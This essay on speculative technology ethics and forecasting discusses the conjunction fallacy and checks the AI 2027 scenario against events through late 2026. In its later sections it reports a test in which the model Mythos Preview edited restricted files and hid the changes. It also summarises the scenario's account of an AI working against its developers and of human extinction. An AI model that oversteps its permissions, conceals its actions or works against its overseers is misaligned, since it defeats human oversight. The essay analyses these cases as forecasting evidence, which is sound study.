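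That makes Grunwald's position similar to Suvin's, since both use a future to examine the society that imagined it. It would also defend some work that seems to have no practical use. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* considers the objection that debates about robot rights are too far-fetched, and gives the philosopher David Gunkel's reply that ethics exists partly to test the limits of accepted moral positions. Such a test can succeed whether or not anyone builds the robot. But Grunwald's proposal also limits what an imagined future can justify. Bradley and Saad, for example, could keep Emma's story as exploration but would need something more to support their worldwide pause on advanced AI.

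Nordmann and Rip had already conceded that speculation is "part of how ethics works and has to work", because philosophers have always used hypothetical cases to ask about right and wrong. The problem arises when an audience mistakes the hypothetical case for an actual development. Nordmann had made a similar point in 2007 about Descartes's evil demon, which philosophers take seriously enough to learn from without believing in it. He even welcomed public debate about enhanced humans as a way for society to reflect on itself.

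With these concessions, the critique applies to writers who need a future to be likely but have argued only that it is possible, and no longer to those who imagine futures to criticise the present or test a principle. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing Nordmann's objections with four ways of using the future, only one of which is prediction. But Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns that even in basic moral philosophy, an extreme case is a fair test of a principle only if the principle is meant to cover such extremes, and that this needs an argument. Several later writers have proposed ways to limit speculation.

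### The list in late 2026

Enough time has passed to compare some of the futures Nordmann criticised with what has happened since. The first row of the table is the "if" half of his example about criminal law. The prediction about memory enhancement comes from a January 2006 newspaper article. He thought the article had made the idea sound likely merely by reporting that people were debating it.

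| Imagined development | When it was due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with ever greater agency | No date | Happening: AI agents are in wide use |
| Human-level AI | Within 50 years of 2006 | Still disputed, but widely taken seriously |
| Brain–computer interface as fast as speech | 2020 | Missed the date, though experimental implants have since come much closer |
| Molecular manufacturing | About 2027 to 2057 | Not yet late, but not in sight |
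| Routine memory enhancement and brain implants, with a life expectancy of 110 | About 2036 | Far off |
| Indefinite life | No date | Far off |

Only the first half of the example about criminal law has come true. AI agents choose many of their own steps, but when one does damage, lawyers still generally look for a person or a company to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* proposes, for software that already exists, letting the law dissolve a misbehaving agent's company, which goes some way towards making the agent itself answerable.

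None of this repairs the argument Nordmann attacked. In 2007 the step from "machines may gain agency" to "we must rewrite the criminal law" lacked a premise about likelihood, and later events don't change that. His judgement of what was believable has held up less well. He called the intelligent machines in Bostrom's essay "something that remains incredible", without giving a probability or a date after which he would reconsider. The word described how AI looked to a well-informed sceptic in 2007, but few such sceptics would use it now. De Jong allows for such change by tying the ethical questions worth asking to a technology's maturity, so a question can be premature one year and urgent a few years later.

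Nordmann could answer that ethicists lost little by waiting. He describes one strategy of joining a debate only once a real issue appears, as ethicists did when scientists began to worry that nanoparticles might be toxic. That works if the technology spreads more slowly than people can write rules for it. Stross's example of the cookie law, which came some fifteen years late, suggests that computing often spreads too quickly. On the other hand, people drafting a criminal code in 2007 would probably have had individual robots in mind. One AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, so a prosecutor using that code would first have to identify which copy to charge.

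Nordmann's scepticism about nanotechnology has held up much better. King and colleagues recount how, after the engineer Eric Drexler described "grey goo" in 1986, the public's idea of the field was dominated by the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world. Drexler later wished he had never coined the term. By 2011 the field's main achievement was producing tiny particles for circuits, textiles and cosmetics, and informed debate had moved on to whether they were poisonous. Even so, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, find a similar risk of speculation in the new ethics of quantum technology.

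Suppose ten imagined technologies each have an independent one-in-ten chance of arriving within twenty years. A sceptic who dismisses all ten will be right about nine on average, but the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Whether the sceptic gave good advice depends on how much harm the technologies that do arrive cause and whether anyone could have prepared for it.

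Nordmann ends his paper with a rule that does not need these probabilities. Critics should examine the visions that justify already funded research, and ask whether that research deserves the money. Human-level AI is a proper subject under this rule today, because several companies raise money by promising to build it. A critic who had reapplied the rule every few years since 2007 would have moved from nanotechnology to AI as funding shifted.

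## Why does a detailed future seem more likely than it is?

Nordmann blamed writers for turning "if this happens" into "this will happen". Readers can also do this on their own, because a future they can picture in detail often seems more likely to them than a vague one. By the laws of probability, added detail makes a future less likely, since every event a writer adds also has to happen.

### Ten likely steps

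Under the conjunction rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two events A and B. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the pair cannot be more probable than A. This holds whether or not the events affect each other. Adding events to a story therefore never makes it more probable, and makes it less probable unless the added events were bound to happen anyway.

Suppose ten things have to happen before one company's score runs a whole city, and each has a 90 per cent chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The story still seems likely to someone who reads it one step at a time, because each event is the one to expect next. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten falls to about 11 per cent. A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

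### The forecasters in Istanbul

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether professionals follow this rule, using 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations.

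The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high guesses than ordinary averages are.) In the same study, a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption was estimated at 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

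Tversky and Kahneman think that when a scenario includes a cause, people tend to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, which is easier than judging how likely both are. Suppose an invasion had a 0.5 per cent chance of happening and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 40 per cent of the time. The chance of both is 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.2 per cent, but a forecaster who starts from 40 per cent may not lower the estimate enough.

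Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When a new group was asked about one man's heart attack and a second, unrelated man's age, only 29 per cent made the mistake. Age helps to explain a heart attack only if both belong to the same person. Scenario writers supply such links as part of their craft, as does a lawyer who guesses at a motive. Adding the guess makes the lawyer's case more coherent but can only make it less probable.

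In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky rejects the objection that the forecasters who saw only the suspension took it to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one statement and had no reason to read it that way. A better objection is that some forecasters may not have thought of an invasion until they read about Poland, and could reasonably have raised their estimate of a suspension once reminded that one was possible. In that case the mistake was mainly that the 0.14 per cent estimate was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages cannot both be right, but not which one was wrong.

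### Linda, James and a machine

Most later research has used character sketches instead of political crises. In the best-known one, Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people understand "and" and "probable" the way the researchers meant them.

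Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, reran with 1,032 people a study that opponents in this dispute had designed together. One group estimated that, on average, 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers. Another group estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists" gave 19.6, so an ambiguous "and" does not seem to be the cause. But the effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 such men were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, which is the right order because the second group is part of the first.

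The error is real, but how often people make it depends on the question as well as the story. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compare earlier studies in which 70 per cent of people made the error when rating likelihood from 0 to 100, but only 22 per cent did when estimating how many people out of 100 fitted each description. None of this work repeats the forecaster study.

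Machines can make this error too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on a similar problem. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version. Perhaps it had learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule.

### Picturing an event

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the result they imagined, but this made no further difference.

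Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973) as judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it can go badly wrong. In the 1983 paper, students expected four pages of a novel to contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but fewer than 5 with "n" as the sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, but every seven-letter word that ends that way also has "n" as its sixth letter.

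In Carroll's other experiment, students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game than students who imagined a bad season. Their predictions of the team's season record did not show the same difference.

In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and both groups came to believe more strongly that what they had imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who were asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

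The evidence on imagination is thinner than the evidence on the Linda problem. Carroll had fewer than a hundred students in each experiment, and the large 2021 replication did not cover this effect. More recent research points the same way: Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more firmly in an imagined event when they can picture it easily and clearly, and when it fits what they know of their own lives. This is a correlation, and people may find it easier to picture what they already expect. If fit with one's own life does matter, a story about a rejected rental application should gain more believability from vivid detail than a story about a machine that covers the Earth in paperclips.

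### Absorbed readers

Reading a novel or watching a film takes much more imagination than these experiments did. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, which involves mental images, emotion and attention. They measured it with a questionnaire. According to OnFiction (2014), a website on the psychology of fiction, readers rated statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."

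In an experiment with 97 people, those who were more absorbed in a story about a psychiatric patient and a murder in a shopping mall held more beliefs that agreed with it. That could partly be because people are more easily absorbed by stories they already agree with. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* similarly found that 152 students rated a story as more realistic the more it absorbed them, but the absorption could have caused the sense of realism or resulted from it. Green and Appel (2024) suggest in a review that absorption makes readers less resistant to persuasion.

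Putting "this is only a scenario" at the top of the page may do little to stop readers from taking the scenario as information. According to Wylie Communications' *Why storytelling matters to communicators*, Green and Brock's readers changed their views just as much when they believed the story was fiction. But the experiment measured beliefs and attitudes, not estimates of probability, so it supports this only indirectly.

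### Evidence from films

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the people he tried to introduce to advanced AI began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that this is a mistake even though nobody believes the films are true.

Yudkowsky's first reason is that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He quotes Bostrom, who observes that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it would not be much fun to watch. Heroes need an enemy they can fight. Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a storyteller has to choose one course of events and cannot write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus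 with 45 per cent.

He also argues that most of the work of answering a hard question is finding the answers worth considering. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a future is detailed enough to be one of 2¹⁰⁰ such possibilities, it takes 98 bits to get down to the last four and only two more to pick the right one. A person who starts by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, does so without the 98 bits of evidence that would make that future worth considering.

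Yudkowsky thinks people who make this mistake treat a film as a historical precedent. The nuclear war that the *Terminator* films date to 29 August 1997 never happened, yet when he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very clever AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might cite something that happened to an Italian city in the fourteenth century. He once made the same mistake, when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone fictional.

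The argument is a sound objection to using invented events as data. Yudkowsky also claims, without testing it, that borrowed stories stop people from imagining anything for themselves. Bakshi's rule that fiction may supply questions but never answers would resolve the main objection. It would not fully satisfy Yudkowsky, because it would still allow questions based on borrowed stories, such as "Will the future be like *The Matrix*?"

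Some people make the same mistake in reverse and dismiss a danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. Being the subject of a film makes an event neither more nor less likely. *Contagion* (2011) is about a new virus that spreads around the world, and anyone who had dismissed the first reports of Covid-19 because they sounded like that film would have been badly wrong.

A resemblance to fiction can still be a reason to ask where a belief came from. If a man fears AI only because he has seen *The Terminator*, pointing this out removes his reason for the fear. He should then return to whatever he thought before he saw the film, which may not be that AI is safe. Rejecting the film's time travel and army of metal skeletons also does little to weaken the broader claim that AI could cause a disaster. By the conjunction rule, that claim is at least as probable as the story of any film that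 illustrates it.

### One outcome, several paths

The same arithmetic that gives readers reason to doubt a detailed story can also lead a sceptic to underestimate how likely its outcome is. Many different paths may lead to that outcome, so a sceptic who shows that one story is improbable has learned little about the outcome's likelihood.

At least four paths could lead to a single company's score deciding who rents a home in the city. Landlords might copy one another until they all used the score, or the company might buy its rivals. Parliament might require landlords to check one register, or insurers might refuse to cover landlords who did not. If each path has an 8 per cent chance of happening by 2045, a novelist's story about any one of them is 92 per cent likely to be wrong. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28 per cent, if the paths are independent, and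 32 per cent if no two can happen together. It would be as low as 8 per cent only if all four always happened together.

In the 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman expected people who judge probability by building scenarios to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example was the success of a plan compared with its failure. A plan with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has a 10 per cent chance of failing at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and less at each later one. No single way of failing has more than a 10 per cent chance, but together they add up to 65 per cent.

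This affects both sides of the argument about AI. Showing that the paperclip story is far-fetched doesn't make any other way of losing control of an AI less likely. But there are also many ways a danger could fail to materialize, most of which would make dull stories.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose landlords, employers and lenders each have a 30 per cent chance of adopting the score, considered separately. Multiplying these gives a 2.7 per cent chance (0.3³) that all three adopt it. But the vendor's data improve with every customer, so each adoption makes the next more likely. If employers have a 70 per cent chance of adopting the score once landlords have, and lenders a 90 per cent chance once both have, the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.7 ×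 0.9, or about 19 per cent, which is seven times as high.

Dependence between events can also make a story less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. If adoption by landlords would cause a scandal and a new law, employers might have only a 5 per cent chance of following them.

These conditional chances are hard to estimate because doing so means imagining a world in which several surprising things have already happened. If lawmakers have allowed the first eight steps, that is a reason to expect them to allow the ninth. A sceptic who forgets this, and never gives any step more than 80 per cent, can make almost any future look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent give a combined chance of 11 per cent, and twenty give about 1 per cent, even if the twenty are only the original ten split in half.

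### When every path looks likely

Listing the possible paths is a natural remedy for neglecting them. If the forecasters in Istanbul had simply not thought of Poland, a list would have helped. But a list can also bring back the original problem, because people have now imagined every path on it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through scenarios in which Canada broke up. The economist Bryan Caplan recounts the exercise in *Mind Wide Open*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Beforehand, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards they added up to 158 per cent on average. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts who specialised in the subject were most affected, while those committed to one big theory were partly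 protected because they dismissed odd possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) describes the same risk among experts who explore alternative versions of history.

Anyone who makes such a list can at least check that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, as they must if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every case. The experts' figures added up to 158 per cent, so dividing each by 1.58 would correct the total and turn a 30 per cent chance into 19 per cent. That assumes every figure was inflated in the same proportion, which is doubtful, since the outcomes with the best stories were probably inflated most. The list also needs an entry for futures that nobody has described, which is easy to leave out because there is nothing to picture.

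## How well have detailed AI scenarios matched events?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the AI scenario that people have checked most closely. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, from mid-2025, when AI assistants are clumsy and expensive, to the arrival of superintelligence around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting this course of events impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go, but they say they aimed for accuracy, and they give dates and figures that other people can check. Their story is therefore a claim about likelihood, unlike the stories of Emma and the tenant.

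### One story, two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his four co-authors wrote the story in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on existing trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 war games in which players acted as companies and governments.

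Their first ending was a catastrophe. They then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. The two versions follow the same story until the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company continues for fear of a Chinese rival, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and rebuilds the system so that people can monitor it. Superintelligence still arrives, but a small group of American executives and officials controls it.

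Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. He also got many things wrong. The successes are impressive, but people are more likely to remember a scenario from 2021 if its predictions were accurate.

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 in 2028, 11 in 2029 and 9 in 2030, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until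 2030, and a story set in 2027 has a 77 per cent chance of being too early. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". So the authors expected events to run somewhat behind their story.

### Marks for the first year

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events were only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. It concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by then, which was too generous because at least one numerical prediction had not.

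The AI Futures Project published a stricter assessment of its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with how fast it moves in the scenario. Overall, progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best score was 72 per cent when the scenario came out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the 13 they expected. OpenAI's sales, however, were running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The race between companies was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain leads its rivals by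 three to nine months. The real lead among American companies was two months at most.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. The project averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead would have made the scenario look much better, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The project reasonably rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than measures of what AI can do.

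Another difficulty came from an error in a graph of the predicted growth in AI's time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes four times out of five. Real progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown by the originally published line, but that line was wrong. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the prediction was the published graph or the model behind it.

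Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even when time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the next doubling can therefore change greatly.

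The project used this pace to estimate dates for the rest of the scenario. OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. The method assumes that the later part of the scenario will be delayed in the same proportion as the earlier part, even though the earlier part mostly extends existing trends and the later part describes AI taking over AI research, which has no precedent.

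In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), with about 75 as their working figure. Some of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that missed on SWE-bench. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, but they found no sign of this. Their largest error was about public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no growth in concern about technology.

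### Five months ahead

By November the authors thought one part of the story was happening ahead of schedule. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

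Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot properly check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

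Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Raising METR's factor of 2 to the power 0.8 gives a similar figure, 1.74. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that point about five months later, in the spring of 2027. The same calculation with METR's outer figures gives 1.2 to 2.4, so "five months ahead" is the middle of a wide range. It also describes one company and one quantity, whereas the 75 per cent in August covered many, so events can be ahead of the scenario in this respect and behind it in others.

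The authors changed their forecasts a great deal in response. They now all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These forecasts have changed direction before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, and in November they changed them again. Less than three months before METR's report, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance even under their most aggressive model. They were right to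 revise their forecasts after such a surprise, but the surprise also means that they had not understood what drives the speed-up, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI may account for less of the speed-up in progress. Companies whose researchers become more productive have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as a cause. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, their answers implied that the models made their own work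 about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 and 1.12, multiply to about 1.4. That happens to match METR's figure for all developers, but it leaves much of Anthropic's doubling unexplained. Tadepalli accepts that AI's true contribution was probably somewhat larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same report very differently. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting.

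A different objection is that the scenario was never close to describing real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares its task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the scenario's tasks are more than 100 times as long as those the companies' AI completes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure is about 12 minutes.

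Reliability explains part of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. An agent that succeeds nearly half the time can help a researcher who checks its work, but it cannot replace that researcher in the way the AI does in OpenBrain's story. Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against the scenario's task lengths than against METR's finding, because a company can speed up its research with unreliable agents as long as it has people to discard the failures.

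### How other forecasters did

Most people who made forecasts in this period underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to 18.

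Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, also reports his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

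A survey from early 2025 gives a fairer comparison with *AI 2027*, because most of its 421 respondents were also worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened. The table adds some longer-range forecasts from Todd's article. Revenue is annualised, meaning current sales are scaled up to a full year.

| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
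|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Survey | 2% | about 0.6% |
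| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

*AI 2027* did well compared with these other forecasts. On most measures it predicted faster progress than occurred, but it missed by less than many other forecasts that were too slow. Part of that advantage comes from the period, because anyone who habitually forecasts fast progress will score well over 18 months of unusually fast progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how hard it was to forecast such fast progress. In January 2026 Cotra expected that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March METR had measured a model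 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. He was right that spending on AI would rise quickly, and it has risen even faster than he expected. But he also expected freely downloadable models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret, and the best Chinese ones now trail the leading models by only a few months. This error matters more than a benchmark forecast that was ten points too high, because his case for guarding AI like a weapon depends on a lead that secrecy can protect.

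### What a match confirms

Let E stand for everything so far that fits the story of OpenBrain. The two versions tell the same story up to the autumn of 2027, so E is equally probable on either. The likelihood ratio is

P(E | race) / P(E | slowdown) = 1.

By Bayes' rule, E does not change the odds between the two endings from what they were in April 2025. Someone who then thought the catastrophe twice as likely as the hopeful ending has no reason in E to revise that estimate. Many readers seem to feel otherwise, probably because they remember the frightening ending, and each headline that resembles the opening reminds them of it.

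E can still make both endings more likely and futures in which AI progress stalls less likely. Suppose a reader initially gives a probability of 10 per cent to something like the race ending, 10 per cent to something like the slowdown ending, and 80 per cent to everything else. The exact stories would deserve far less, by the conjunction rule. If E was certain under either ending and had a 50 per cent chance otherwise, the probability of each ending rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4), or about 17 per cent. If E had a 90 per cent chance otherwise, it rises only to about 11 per cent.

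Much of E was easy to predict. The AI Futures Project said so in its February grading about one passage, which describes companies training models to follow a written specification of how to behave. Companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. The 2025 survey provides better evidence on this point. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later. Someone can therefore predict a year of benchmark results correctly and still be wrong about what they lead to.

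E also grows if readers are lenient about what counts as a match. The *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes an "unnerving number of parallels" after one year. It comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original timelines and was the most cautious contributor. The update's best example is hacking. In the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic then limited access to about 40 organisations, and OpenBrain also restricts one of its models in the story.

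The story matches events much more loosely on relations between AI companies and the government. In the story, OpenBrain works closely with the American government and sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the decision. Both involve politics and safety, but the real company and government are in court rather than working together. FutureSearch's writer admits that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right. The writer moved FutureSearch's forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, which seems about right for evidence of this kind.

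METR's finding is more informative. AI that speeds up AI research drives OpenBrain's story, and people who expected slow progress would have thought it unlikely by 2026. The finding makes a future of the same general kind more likely, but it does not make either ending more likely than the other, because the speed-up happens in both.

The two versions of the story split after OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it, and they differ in what the company does next. Even clear proof that a real AI system was working against its makers would therefore not favour either version. In one test, Mythos Preview edited restricted files and then hid the changes, which is the sort of behaviour that leads up to the company's decision in both. The relevant evidence is about how people act, such as whether a leading developer will stop when its own researchers warn it and a rival is only two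 months behind.

### From capability to effects

A forecaster could also predict every AI capability correctly and still misjudge the effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think a hospital or a court will still need time to reorganise its work around a new system, however capable that system is.

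The record partly supports them. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted most benchmark results fairly accurately but were much less accurate about revenue and public concern. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. AI also does best on tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Kapoor said this kind of shortfall did not surprise him.

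Organisations bought almost twice as much AI as a group of enthusiasts predicted, which is more than one would expect if they were slow to change. But buying a tool is quicker than reorganising around it, so high sales are compatible with small effects for some years.

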